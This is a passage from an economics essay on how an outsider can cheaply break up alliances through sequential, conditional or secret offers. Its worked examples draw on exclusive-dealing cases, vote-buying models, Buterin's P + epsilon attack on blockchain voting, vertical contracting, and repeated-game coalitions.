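*Lorain Journal* comes closer. A local newspaper in Ohio told businesses that it would carry their advertisements only if they stayed off a new radio station, WEOL. A radio station in a small town might well fail without local advertisers, and if the advertisers expected it to fail, the threat would have cost the newspaper little. But Rasmusen and colleagues raise doubts. Advertisers in a small town might know one another well enough to resist together, although there were at least 54 of them. Critics of the court's decision also argued that the boycott took only about 15% of the station's revenue, too little to close it.

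The remaining doubt applies well beyond newspapers, because excluding a rival cheaply works best before the rival has entered the market. WEOL was already on the air, so an advertiser who gave it up lost something at once, even if the station was going to fail later, and would want payment for that.

Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley wrote in *Exclusive Dealing* (2013) that antitrust scholars had come to accept Bork's basic ideas. Economists had meanwhile modelled various special cases in which exclusive contracts do harm, and the three considered some of these plausible.

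### Approaching the members in turn

The same three members can coordinate as well as before, but the offerer now approaches them one at a time, making a single offer to member 1, then member 2, then member 3. Everyone sees what has happened so far. Working backwards from member 3's decision shows what each member will accept.

1. Suppose one member has already signed when the offerer reaches member 3. Member 3 is now pivotal. It gets 12 by refusing, so the offerer must pay 12, and will do so if G is more than 12.
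2. Suppose member 1 has signed and the offerer is talking to member 2. If member 2 refuses, the offerer will go on and buy member 3 for 12. The alliance will fail and member 2 will get nothing. Member 2 therefore accepts almost nothing.
3. Suppose instead that member 1 has refused. The offerer now needs both of the others. Either could save the alliance by refusing, so each must get 12. The offerer will pay the 24 only if G is more than 24.
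4. Member 1 can foresee all this. If G is between 12 and 24, the offerer will give up after a refusal, so member 1 can count on 12 and will not sign for less. If G is above 24, the offerer will carry on without member 1, who would then end up with nothing. Member 1 accepts almost nothing, and so does member 2.

| Offerer's gain from a breakup | Offers made at once | Offers made in sequence |
|---|---|---|
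| G below 12 | Alliance holds | Alliance holds |
| G from 12 to 24 | Alliance holds | Alliance fails, at a cost of 12 |
| G above 24 | Alliance fails, at a cost of 24 | Alliance fails, at almost no cost |

Whenever the alliance fails, its members lose a total of 36. An offerer with a G of 20 pays member 1 enough to cover its loss, pays members 2 and 3 almost nothing, and keeps 8. An offerer with a G of 30 keeps nearly all of the 30.

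The offerer who gains more pays less because its willingness to spend 24 on members 2 and 3 makes member 1's refusal pointless. Member 1 signs, so the offerer never has to spend the 24.

Everyone in this sequence correctly predicts what the others will do, so better communication would not help much. If G is 30 and members 1 and 2 promise each other to refuse, the offerer will offer member 2 slightly more than 12 once member 1 has kept its word, and member 2 will do better by breaking the promise. Member 1 knows this before it refuses, so it can't rely on the promise.

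Extra members can make an alliance easier to break. If a fourth member who also gets 12 joins, and two signatures are still enough to break the alliance, any offerer with a G above 12 can break it for almost nothing, even though it is now worth 48. If member 1 refuses, the offerer can use the three-member sequence on the others, which costs only 12, so member 1 gains nothing by refusing. If instead all three members of a three-member alliance had to sign to break it, any one of them could save it by refusing. Each would then hold out for 12, and the offerer would have to pay 36.

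### When the alliance weakens by degrees

The three-member alliance fails all at once, when the second member signs. In *Contracts and Externalities* (Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray, 2003; final version 2006), members lose strength gradually as others sign. Each free member is better off when more members remain free. Genicot and Ray explicitly rule out coordination failures, so any harm to the members does not come from misplaced pessimism.

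In the first version of the game, the offerer cannot return to a member who has refused. The game then has a single equilibrium, with two phases. The offerer first makes simultaneous offers to some of the members, on good terms that vary from one member to another. It then approaches the rest one at a time, and the payments drop abruptly to close to the worst that a free member could ever get.

For example, with slightly different numbers, suppose a free member gets 12 if all three members are free, 6 if two are free and 2 if it is the only one left, and the offerer gains 8 from every signature.

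Once member 1 has signed, the other two are in a weak position. If member 2 refuses, the offerer will pay member 3 the 6 it could get by staying free, since 6 is less than 8. Member 2 would then be the only free member and get 2, so it signs for 2. That leaves member 3 as the only free member, so it also signs for 2.

Member 1 is in a much stronger position and can hold out for 12. If it refuses, member 2 can keep all three free by refusing too, because the offerer won't pay 12 for a last signature worth 8. The offerer would therefore have to pay member 2 the full 12 and then pay member 3 another 6. That is 18 for two signatures worth 16, so the offerer would give up.

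The offerer pays the three members 12, 2 and 2, a total of 16 for signatures worth 24. Together, the members had 36 and now have 16. Paying one member well was enough to make a losing campaign against the rest profitable. In a larger alliance, the offerer may have to pay several members well before the others lose their bargaining power.

An outsider who can come back with new offers faces more resistance, because members who refuse keep the benefits of freedom while they wait for the next offer. Genicot and Ray find many equilibria in this version. In some, the members hold the outsider off for a time, but in all of them they eventually give in.

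To see why, suppose the payoffs in the example are amounts per period and contracts last forever. The offerer proposes 12 a period to member 1, 6 to member 2 and 2 to member 3. Member 1 cannot do better than 12 by staying free, so slightly more will persuade it to sign. Once member 1 has signed, member 2 cannot do better than 6, and once both have signed, member 3 cannot do better than 2. The offerer pays 20 a period for signatures worth 24. Since it can secure 4 a period whenever it chooses, it won't accept less. The members therefore cannot keep their 36 indefinitely, and on average they get no more than 32 a period between them.

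The same reasoning limits the delay. No member will sign for less than 2, so the offerer can earn at most 18 a period. Let the discount factor δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next period relative to this one. Earning 18 a period after a wait of T periods is worth 18δᵀ a period today. If this is less than 4, the offerer does better to pay up now. The members can therefore hold out for at most 14 periods if δ is 0.9, and 149 if δ is 0.99.

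Delays can be very long when players are patient, and the members benefit from them, but patient players also care more about what comes after the delay. Genicot and Ray prove that as δ approaches 1, the longest possible delay grows without limit, but the members' average payoff stays below the payoff of full freedom, which they had before the offerer arrived, by a gap that does not close.

### What the prices depend on

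All of these prices assume that the members know how much the offerer stands to gain. In the original example, with offers in sequence, an offerer with a G of 10 cannot profitably break the alliance if the members know that G is 10. If they believe it is 30, members 1 and 2 will sign for almost nothing, and the bluff succeeds. Doubt about G is enough to lower the price, because if member 1 thinks that G is equally likely to be 20 or 30, and the offer reveals nothing about which, refusing is worth only 6 on average. An offerer therefore benefits from looking rich and determined, so the members have good reason to find out whether it is.

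The members also see one another's offers. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are secret and a member who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the others got the offers they expected.

The offerer's promises to pay must also be binding, as in the two-member example. A stronger commitment would help it further. With a G of 20, the offerer would lose 4 by buying members 2 and 3 for 24, so it stops if member 1 refuses, which lets member 1 demand 12. If the offerer had irrevocably set aside 24 to spend on the other two after a refusal, member 1 would sign for almost nothing, and the offerer would never have to spend the fund. Commitment can also hurt the offerer, since a member who knows that it will come back with another offer may hold out for one.

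Finally, the members have no binding pact. With a G of 20, members 2 and 3 stand to lose 24 if member 1 signs. They could promise member 1 slightly more than 4 each for refusing, which would raise its payoff from refusing above 20, the most the offerer could afford to pay. Member 1 would stay, the offerer would give up, and members 2 and 3 would keep almost 8 each. This works only if member 1 can rely on the promise and neither member 2 nor member 3 leaves the other to pay. With a G of 30, a promise to member 1 alone would not be enough, because the offerer would turn to members 2 and 3. The pact would have to bind at least two of the three. As long as G is below 36, the members together have more to lose than the offerer has to gain, so a pact they could enforce at little cost would be worth making.

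## Payments that depend on what the other members do

In the last section, the offerer promised each member a fixed payment for signing. An offerer can do better by making each payment also depend on the other members' choices.

A committee of five decides by majority vote on a proposal that would cost each member 10, so all five form an alliance to vote no. An offerer promises each member 11 for a decisive yes vote and 0.1 for any other yes vote. A yes vote is decisive when exactly two other members also vote yes, because the proposal would have failed without it.

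| Other members voting yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so the proposal passes by 5 to 0. No single vote is then decisive, so the offerer pays each of the five members 0.1, for a total of 0.5, and causes a loss of 50.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed promises of payment that depend on how the other members vote in *Bribing Voters* (2007). These promises work only if the offerer can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. A 2004 version of the paper gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price and build on it.

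The tiny offers in the last section worked only if members expected one another to sign. Here, a member who is certain that the others will vote no still does better by voting yes. These offers work even if they are secret, because no member needs to know what the others might receive. Talking to one another doesn't help the members resist, because they are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would do better by breaking a promise to vote no.

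If one person with the same loss of 10 decided alone, the offerer would have to pay that person more than 10. Buying the decision from the committee of five costs a twentieth as much, so adding members has made it cheaper.

The offerer can make the promise to just four of the five members. The vote is then 4 to 1, nobody is decisive, and the offerer pays 0.4 in total. With only three promises, the vote would be 3 to 2, every yes vote would be decisive, and the offerer would owe 33. If the proposal needed a unanimous vote, all five yes votes would be decisive and the offerer would owe 55.

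The offerer also doesn't need to know exactly how much each member stands to lose. Dal Bó's original working paper, *Bribing Voters* (2000), shows that knowing an upper limit is enough. If no loss can exceed 100, the offerer can promise 101 for a decisive vote and still won't have to pay it.

### Promises owed only if the scheme fails

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a similar scheme in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a statement is true. Everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward P, and everyone else gets nothing. This is meant to make users vote truthfully because they expect others to do so.

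Suppose the statement is false. An attacker promises P + ε, slightly more than the reward, to everyone who votes "true", but only if "false" wins.

| | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "false" | P | P + ε |
| Majority votes "true" | 0 | P |

Voting "true" pays more in both rows. If everyone therefore votes "true", that side wins and the attacker owes nothing. Dal Bó's offerer compensates members whose votes are decisive, while this attacker insures them against being on the losing side.

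The table leaves out the case where one voter's choice decides the result. This case matters if voters care which side wins, as DanielVarga's post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) and the comments on it showed. In his version, each of 99 players gets 10 for matching the majority but loses 1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker promises to pay 11 to each player who helped, if the attack fails.

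One commenter pointed out that helping is not always best. If the other 98 players are evenly split, the last player gets 10 by resisting and 9 by helping. So a split of 50 to 49 against the attacker is an equilibrium, and the attacker would owe 49 × 11 = 539. Dal Bó's larger payment for decisive votes removes this equilibrium.

Buterin replied that such a precise split could not last among many players who make mistakes, and that he prefers to treat the chance that one player decides the outcome as zero. That assumption seems reasonable for thousands of anonymous users, but much less so for a board of five.

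Both schemes depend on a promise to pay a lot in circumstances that the offerer expects never to arise. A court is unlikely to enforce a bribe, so the offerer needs another way to make the promise credible, such as reputation or a third party who holds the money. Buterin also suggests an Ethereum contract.

An Ethereum contract is a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold money and release it automatically when set conditions are met. If the offerer cannot withdraw the money or change the program, the members don't have to trust the offerer, or even know who it is. A stranger who will make only one offer can then be as credible as a company with a long record. The offerer still has to lock up enough to cover the worst case, which is 33 in the committee of five, but it gets the money back if the scheme works. The program also needs reliable information about the votes, which is easy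 to supply when the votes are on the blockchain but harder when they take place in a boardroom.

Without such a contract, members may doubt that an offerer would pay more for a decision than the offerer gains from it. Dal Bó considers a committee of three that ignores any set of promises adding up to more than the offerer's gain. The offerer can still win while paying almost nothing if all the offers are public and the gain exceeds the combined losses of at least one pair of members, since two members form a majority.

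Buterin discusses two defences. One is to make voters put down deposits, which they lose if they are in the minority of a close vote. The attacker then has to promise more than the deposit, but still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. The other is for voters to coordinate so that 51% vote "false" and 49% vote "true". "False" wins, and the attacker has to pay the 49%. But anyone in the 51% would get slightly more by switching sides, so the plan tends to fail.

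Buterin argues that Bitcoin has the same weakness. Its miners, who use computing power to extend the ledger, earned 25 bitcoins at the time for adding to the winning version and nothing for adding to a losing one. An attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who worked on a fraudulent version if that version lost. In theory, this leaves Bitcoin with almost no margin of safety. Buterin acknowledged that it had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic that an attacker couldn't be sure of succeeding.

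### When the offerer can write any contract

Dal Bó assumes that money flows only from the offerer to the members. Segal also allows members to pay the offerer, and lets every term of the contract depend on who accepts. He proves that the best contract for the offerer makes every member pivotal. If one member refuses, the contract produces the worst outcome for that member. If everyone accepts, it produces the outcome with the highest total payoff for the offerer and the members, and the offerer keeps as much of that total as possible.

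In the committee of five, such a contract could have these terms:

- If all five members accept, each pays the offerer 9.9 and the offerer drops the proposal.
- If anyone refuses, those who accepted must vote yes, and the offerer pays each of them 11.

If the other four accept, a member who refuses loses 10, because the four yes votes pass the proposal, while a member who accepts loses only 9.9. If at least one other member refuses, accepting brings in 11, which more than covers the loss of 10. Accepting is always better, so the offerer collects 49.5 and the proposal never passes.

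This is a protection racket, and it works even if the offerer doesn't want the proposal. Segal would call the result efficient as long as the proposal is worth less than 50 to the offerer, because dropping it gives the highest total payoff. In Dal Bó's model, the offerer cannot charge the members for dropping the proposal, so it can profit only by getting the proposal passed, even if it gains very little from it.

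When each acceptance helps those who refuse, the harshest punishment for a refusal is to make no deal with anyone. For example, a raider who would improve a company can offer to buy all its shares at their current value, on condition that every shareholder sells. No shareholder can then profit from the improvement by holding out, because a single refusal would cancel the purchase and the company would not be improved.

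Such contracts become fragile in large groups if some replies go missing. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of failing to reply, and the offerer has to treat silence as a refusal. In a group of five, everyone replies 95% of the time. In a group of 1,000, everyone replies only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the offerer would almost always have to carry out its threat.

The offer could allow for some missing replies, but then one refusal would seldom matter. Even with the best possible cutoff, a single reply would change the result about one time in eight among 1,000 members, and one time in eighty among 100,000. Segal proves that as the group grows, the offerer eventually does no better than if members took the overall outcome as given, provided the chance of a missing reply falls towards zero slowly enough that the expected number of missing replies keeps rising.

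The protection racket then fails, because nobody will pay 9.9 to prevent an outcome they can't affect. The conditional takeover bid fails for the same reason. But a member who can't affect the outcome will still accept 0.1 to vote yes, so noise does not protect a large alliance from cheap offers.

Noise raises the expected cost of buying a small committee. If each of the five members has a one in ten chance of voting no by mistake, the vote comes out at 3 to 2 about 7% of the time, and the offerer then owes 33. The offerer's average cost rises from 0.5 to about 2.8, which is still far below the members' loss.

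### What secret ballots do to the price

An offerer who can't see how members vote can't single out decisive votes, but it can still promise payments that depend on the result. In the committee of five, it would promise three members slightly more than 10 each if the proposal passes, which raises the cost of Dal Bó's scheme from 0.5 to about 30. The cost is also about 30 if the offerer can see the votes but can only promise each member a fixed sum for voting yes. Neither restriction stops an offerer who gains between 30 and 50, even though the members together lose more than it gains.

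If the vote totals are published, the offerer can also tie its promises to them. Dal Bó finds that in committees of more than three, such promises can make a unanimous yes vote the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, again at almost no cost. But every voter would have to know all the promises and work through a complicated argument, so in a general election the offerer would probably have to advertise its bribes in the newspapers.

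Payments for a member's own vote can also cost less than Dal Bó's figure if members are unsure of one another's losses. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), three members each know only their own loss, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An offerer who approaches only two members has to pay each of them 1, or 2 in total, to be sure of winning.

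If the offerer approaches all three members, each must consider whether their vote will matter. Suppose members accept if their loss is below some level v. Exactly one of the other two then accepts with probability 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is v expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27. If the offerer promises each member slightly more than that, all three will accept, at a total cost of about 8/9. Buying an extra vote cuts the cost by more than half. In larger committees, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the number of votes required, or everyone if there are too few members for that.

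Secret voting also makes it harder for the public to hold members to account. Suppose each member of the committee of five represents voters who will punish a yes vote if they see it, and the member would need c to make up for the punishment. With public votes, the offerer can either pay all five members c each or buy three of them outright for 10 + c each. With secret votes, Dal Bó assumes that the public replaces the whole committee if the proposal passes, so the offerer must pay 3 × (10 + c). If c is 2, the offerer pays 10 with public votes and 36 with secret ones. If c is 15 or more, the offerer pays the same either way, but public voting has the advantage that voters can remove the members who voted yes and keep the others.

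### A second bidder

Dal Bó suggests that his scheme may help explain why political favours seem so cheap. He cites a study in which American interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on influence. This ratio doesn't show that anyone makes such promises, since legislators may have supported many of the policies anyway. Such cheap influence should also attract rival buyers. Dal Bó agrees that a rival would end free capture, but replies that it can survive if entering the contest costs rivals even a little.

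In the committee of five, a rival could disrupt the scheme by promising 0.2 for every no vote. Members whose votes are not decisive would then prefer to vote no. If all five vote no, the proposal fails and the rival pays 1. In another equilibrium, exactly three members vote yes and the proposal passes, but all three votes are decisive, so the offerer owes 33. The offerer could respond to the rival by raising its own small payment, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes the last offer.

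In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) study two vote buyers who move in turn. The losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's majority. They find that buying more votes than necessary can be cheaper than buying a bare majority. In their model, members care about how they vote and not about the result.

Suppose each of the five members would vote yes for a payment of 1, and a rival will spend up to 6 to block the proposal. Without the rival, three votes would cost the first buyer 3. If the rival is bidding, the first buyer must pay each member enough that the rival cannot afford to win back the votes it needs.

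| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Price per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 15 |

The rival raises the price from 3 to 15 without spending anything, and buying all five votes becomes the cheapest plan. If members were more reluctant and needed 10 each to vote yes, buying three, four or five votes would cost 48, 52 or 60 respectively, and a bare majority would be cheapest again.

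Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and corrected it by assuming that the winning buyer leaves at least one member of its coalition unbribed.

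## When members cannot see each other's offers

In the three-member alliance, an offerer who bids openly for everyone at once buys members 1 and 2 for slightly more than 12 each and pays member 3 nothing. This plan fails if the offers are secret, because the offerer has a reason to deviate from it.

Suppose each member sees only its own offer. The offerer can drop its offer to member 2 and offer member 3 0.1 instead. Member 3 still expects members 1 and 2 to sign for 12 each, so it thinks the alliance will break up anyway and signs for 0.1. The offerer gets its two signatures for 12.1 instead of 24.

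In an equilibrium, members' expectations must be correct, so they can't expect an offerer to pay 24 for something it can get for 12.1. The cheaper plan isn't stable either, because if member 3 expected the offerer to buy only members 1 and 3, member 3 would know that it was pivotal and would hold out for 12.

### What a member makes of a surprise

This argument depends on how member 3 interprets an unexpected offer. The usual equilibrium concept for such games requires members' beliefs to be correct as long as everyone follows the plan, but it allows almost any belief after an unexpected offer. Economists therefore add an assumption about those beliefs, usually one of two.

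With passive beliefs, a member who gets an unexpected offer still believes that the others got the offers it expected them to get. Member 3 reasoned this way above. One justification, from McAfee and Schwartz (1995) in *The non-existence of pairwise-proof equilibrium*, is that the member may see the unexpected offer as a mistake unrelated to the other offers, perhaps because the offerer sends a different agent to each member.

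A member with wary beliefs treats an unexpected offer as deliberate. It assumes that the offerer has made the other members whatever offers suit the offerer best, given the offer this member received.

A wary member 3 might seem likely to see through the trick, but it takes the 0.1 as well:

1. The plan costs 24 only if every member refuses anything below 12. Otherwise the offerer would pay less.
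2. When member 3 gets an offer of 0.1, it therefore assumes that the offerer expects a refusal.
3. An offerer who expects member 3 to refuse needs both of the others, so its best choice is to pay each of them 12.
4. Member 3 concludes that the alliance will fail whatever it does, and accepts. But then it does not refuse everything below 12, which contradicts step 1.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, prove that a seller who offers exclusive contracts to keep out a rival cannot succeed by divide and conquer if buyers cannot see each other's offers and have passive or wary beliefs. Their 2017 result, which covers only passive beliefs, also applies to labour relations, lawsuit settlements and the adoption of new technology.

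Divide-and-conquer can still work if members hold certain beliefs about each other's offers. If member 3 assumes that everyone got the same offer it did, an offer of 0.1 suggests that the others also got 0.1 and will refuse. Member 3 then refuses too, and the offerer gains nothing by cheating. But an offerer would have little reason to make three offers that it expects all three members to refuse. In slides with the same title as the 2016 paper, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) call the beliefs that support divide-and-conquer "strong and unrealistic". A member who holds any of these beliefs must think that the offerer either chose its other offers badly or is wrong about who will accept.

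### What secrecy does not prevent

All three members may still sign for almost nothing because each expects the others to sign. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that such outcomes survive whatever members believe after an unexpected offer. The offerer already gets what it wants for almost nothing, so it has no reason to change its offers.

Secrecy makes this outcome worse for the members. With visible offers, all three might sign for 5 each, and the offerer might not cut anyone's payment for fear that the others would notice and start refusing. With secret offers, the offerer can withdraw member 2's payment without the others knowing, and if member 2 then refuses, the other two signatures are enough. The same applies to each member, so nobody gets anything.

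The alliance may still break up even though the divide-and-conquer plan fails. An offerer with a G of 30 can always pay two members slightly more than 12 each. Both will accept, regardless of what they believe about the others, because staying in the alliance never pays more than 12. But if the two members expected this, the offerer would no longer pay both in full. If no one randomises, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which all three members sign for almost nothing.

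With a G of 20, the alliance can hold, because two full payments cost 24. Secrecy may help it here. Open offers in sequence broke the alliance for 12 only because the other members could see that member 1 had signed. If member 1's contract is secret, member 2 has only the offerer's claim that it exists, and the offerer would make that claim even if member 1 had not signed. With passive beliefs, member 2 still thinks that member 1 is in the alliance, and refuses. A more suspicious member 2 might take the offer as a sign that member 1 has left, and accept. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer leave offers in sequence out of their model because it is hard to say which beliefs would be sensible.

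An offerer that deals with the members only once may therefore want to publish its offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that a seller could make binding public announcements, or set clear rules about which customers qualify for payment, such as those who buy above a certain quantity. It could still make secret offers to other customers, but it would find it hard to withhold payment from those who met the conditions. Their result also assumes identical buyers, and would not cover a buyer large enough to support the rival alone. (In repeated dealings secrecy can help the offerer, by hiding a payment from members who would punish it.)

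### A supplier who undercuts its own customers

Secrecy can also hurt an offerer that wants to limit how many deals it makes. The standard example is a supplier that sells to competing shops. In a scaled-up version of an example from Segal, supplies cost nothing to make and the retail price is 12 minus the total number of units on sale. The supplier and shops can together earn at most 36, by selling 6 units at a price of 6. If two shops can see each other's contracts, the supplier charges each one 18 for 3 units and collects all 36.

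Suppose the contracts are secret and shop 1 has paid 18 for its 3 units. The supplier and shop 2 can together earn more by trading 4.5 units instead of 3. The retail price drops to 4.5, and shop 2 takes in 20.25 instead of 18. The supplier can take the extra 2.25. Shop 1 takes in only 13.5, so it loses 4.5.

Shop 1 can foresee this, so it won't pay 18. With passive beliefs, the temptation disappears only when each shop buys 4 units. The price is then 4 and the supplier collects 32. More shops make the problem worse:

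| Shops | Units per shop | Retail price | Supplier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The supplier can't solve this by selling all 6 units to shop 1 for 36. Shop 1 would expect it to sell 3 more to shop 2, which would cut the price to 3 and leave shop 1 with 18. Hart and Tirole (1990) point out in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that the supplier needs public offers, an exclusive contract that a court will enforce, or a merger with one of the shops. After a merger, every unit sold to the other shop would reduce the merged firm's profit.

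Exclusive contracts can be hard to enforce because a shop may be unable to check what leaves the supplier's warehouse, and buyers outside the industry may resell to the shop's competitor. McAfee and Schwartz (1994) show in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* that a promise to treat all customers alike, though it looks like an easier remedy, generally fails to stop the supplier from favouring one customer at another's expense. They suggest that this failure could explain why exclusive arrangements are so common, and why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little over time.

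A member of an alliance is in the same position as shop 1 if its reward for leaving is a privilege that loses value when shared, such as favoured access to a market. Whoever makes the offer may secretly offer the same privilege to the next member. A member who suspects this will want more of the privilege, or some cash, before agreeing to leave.

### Comparing public and secret contracts

Segal compares the two kinds of contract in general. With public offers, as before, member i pays uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ). With secret offers and passive beliefs, member i doesn't see the other deals and relies on what it expects them to be, x̂₋ᵢ. The offerer can then charge

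tᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, x̂₋ᵢ).

In equilibrium, the deals that members expect must be the ones that the offerer actually wants to make.

When offers are secret, changing one member's deal no longer lowers what another expects to get by refusing, so the offerer can't profit by making refusal worse. But harm to others who have signed no longer reduces what they will pay either, so the offerer ignores it. Public offers therefore lead to bad outcomes when deals affect members who refuse, and secret offers do so when deals affect members who sign. If one member's deal affects another equally whether or not the other signs, public and secret offers have the same outcome.

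| Setting | Effect on others who sign | Effect on those who refuse | Which offers give the higher total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies for competing shops | Harm | None | Public |
| A technology that improves as more people use it | Help | None | Public |
| Exclusive contracts that keep out a rival | None | Harm | Secret |
| Takeover by a raider who would loot the company | None | Harm | Secret |
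| Takeover by a raider who would improve the company | None | Help | Secret |

The totals count only the offerer and the members, and they may be equal. In the takeover rows, each shareholder sells everything or nothing. The three-member alliance has the same externalities as the exclusive contracts. A member who has signed no longer cares what the others do, but one who refuses can lose 12.

Segal concludes that in the last three settings, legal limits on the offerer's power to make public commitments would raise the total payoff, except when a raider would improve the company. In that case, if offers are secret, each shareholder expects the others to sell and so demands nearly the full improved value of their own shares. The takeover is efficient, but the raider may not recover the cost of preparing a bid, so it may never make one.

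Including outsiders' gains and losses can also change the ranking. In the two-shop example, secrecy costs the supplier and shops 4 in total, but consumers gain 14 from the lower price.

### How much depends on the assumed beliefs

One objection is that these results depend on an assumption about what people think in situations that should never arise, and other beliefs lead to very different results. If each shop assumes that its competitor always gets the same contract, the supplier can earn the full 36 even when its offers are secret. If a shop reacts to any surprise by assuming that the supplier has flooded the market, it will refuse every unexpected offer, and almost any outcome can be an equilibrium.

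Passive beliefs are sometimes unreasonable, too. Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Structural empirical analysis of contracting in vertical markets*, describe a manufacturer that can make only 10 units and plans to sell 4 to each of two retailers. If it offers 7 to one of them, that retailer can't sensibly believe that the other will still get 4.

With passive beliefs, there may also be no equilibrium. McAfee and Schwartz (1995) study a supplier that charges a fixed fee plus a price per unit, and shops that learn each other's terms before deciding how much to sell. The supplier and any one shop gain by lowering that shop's unit price, because its competitors then sell less. With three or more shops, a straight-line demand curve and high enough production costs, the only unit prices that remove this incentive are so low that the supplier would lose money. Rey and Vergé (2004), in *Bilateral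 Control with Vertical Contracts*, consider wary beliefs more plausible than passive ones in many situations. They find that equilibria with wary beliefs exist in a broad range of cases, and that in these equilibria the supplier still undercuts its customers.

In 2003, Segal and Whinston found a way to limit the possible outcomes without assuming what each shop believes about the others' offers. As Lee and colleagues explain, the method relies on an offer that a shop will accept whatever it believes. Suppose the retail price is still 12 minus the total on sale, but the cost of making one more unit now equals the number already made. A monopolist would sell 4 units. When 6 units are sold, the price and the cost of one more unit are both 6.

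The supplier offers a shop a contract that lets the supplier decide, after signing, how many units to deliver at 6 each. If the other shops have fewer than 6 units between them, the supplier will bring the total up to 6 units, since each of those units costs less than 6 to make. The retail price will then be 6, so the shop will break even. If the others have 6 units or more, the supplier will deliver nothing. The shop can't lose money, so a tiny payment is enough to make it sign.

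This gives the supplier a fallback that every equilibrium has to match. Suppose the shops buy Q units in total, fewer than 6, and one of them buys q. If the supplier secretly switches that shop to the new contract, it gives up at most (6 − Q)q on the units it was already selling there, and gains ½(6 − Q)² on the additional ones. The switch must not be profitable, so every shop must be buying at least ½(6 − Q). Adding this up over n shops gives

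Q ≥ 6n/(n + 2).

Segal and Whinston also show that the total cannot exceed 6.

| Shops | Lowest possible total | Total with passive beliefs | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.71 | 6 |
| 100 | 5.88 | 5.97 | 6 |

With more than four shops, the supplier cannot hold sales down to the monopoly level of 4, whatever the shops believe. With a hundred shops, their beliefs hardly matter. Segal and Whinston find that the same limits apply to a wide class of procedures in which the supplier bargains with each shop separately, so an observer can apply them without knowing exactly how the bargaining works.

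The limits answer the objection well for large groups but only partly for small ones. With two shops, the total can be anywhere from 3 to 6, which includes the monopoly outcome. The lower limit also depends on rising costs, and it drops to zero if every unit costs the same to make, as in the earlier example.

By the same reasoning, an offerer with a G of 30 can always pay two members in full, so it must earn at least about 6 from the three-member alliance in every equilibrium. This doesn't determine whether the breakup costs 24 or almost nothing. But payments that depend on the other members' choices, like Dal Bó's, would make it cheap even if the offers were secret.

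## Repeated dealings: punishing defectors, and how secret payments defeat punishment

In every case so far, a member who took an offer faced no consequences later. But many alliances last for years, so the remaining members can treat someone who leaves worse afterward. Kiribati stopped exempting Spanish boats under pressure from the other tuna states, which it had to keep dealing with. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) ask when the threat of worse treatment can hold a group together. They begin with the roommates problem.

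### Three people and a room for two

Ann, Bella and Carol decide who will share a room for two. The table shows what the person in each row gets from sharing with the person in each column. The 1s are what each gets alone.

| | Ann | Bella | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bella | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If Ann, Bella and Carol choose only once whom to live with, no pairing is stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella would leave Ann for Carol, who would rather live with Bella than alone. Carol would then leave Bella for Ann, and Ann would leave Carol for Bella.

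Now suppose they choose again every month. Ann and Bella share, and all three expect that anyone who deserts her roommate will live alone from the next month on, while the other two share. Ali and Liu express a stream of payoffs as an average per period, in which the present period has a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods together have a weight of δ. If Bella deserts Ann for Carol, she gets 3 this month and 1 in every later month, an average of

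3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ.

Staying with Ann gives her 2, so she stays if δ is at least 1/2.

The punishment must also be stable. Once Bella is alone, Ann and Carol share, and Ann would rather have Bella back. But if Ann deserted Carol, Ann would live alone, so she faces the same choice between 3 − 2δ and 2. Carol faces this choice too if she shares with Bella.

Carol would go unpunished for tempting Bella away. She would even benefit, getting 2 in the month of the desertion and 3 in every month after it. This doesn't matter, because Carol can't share with Bella unless Bella agrees.

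### Stability against groups

A plan specifies what everyone will do after every possible course of events, including desertions. A subgroup C profitably blocks the plan if, at some point, it can make a move a′ such that every member i of C gains:

(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ(after the block) > Uᵢ(without the block).

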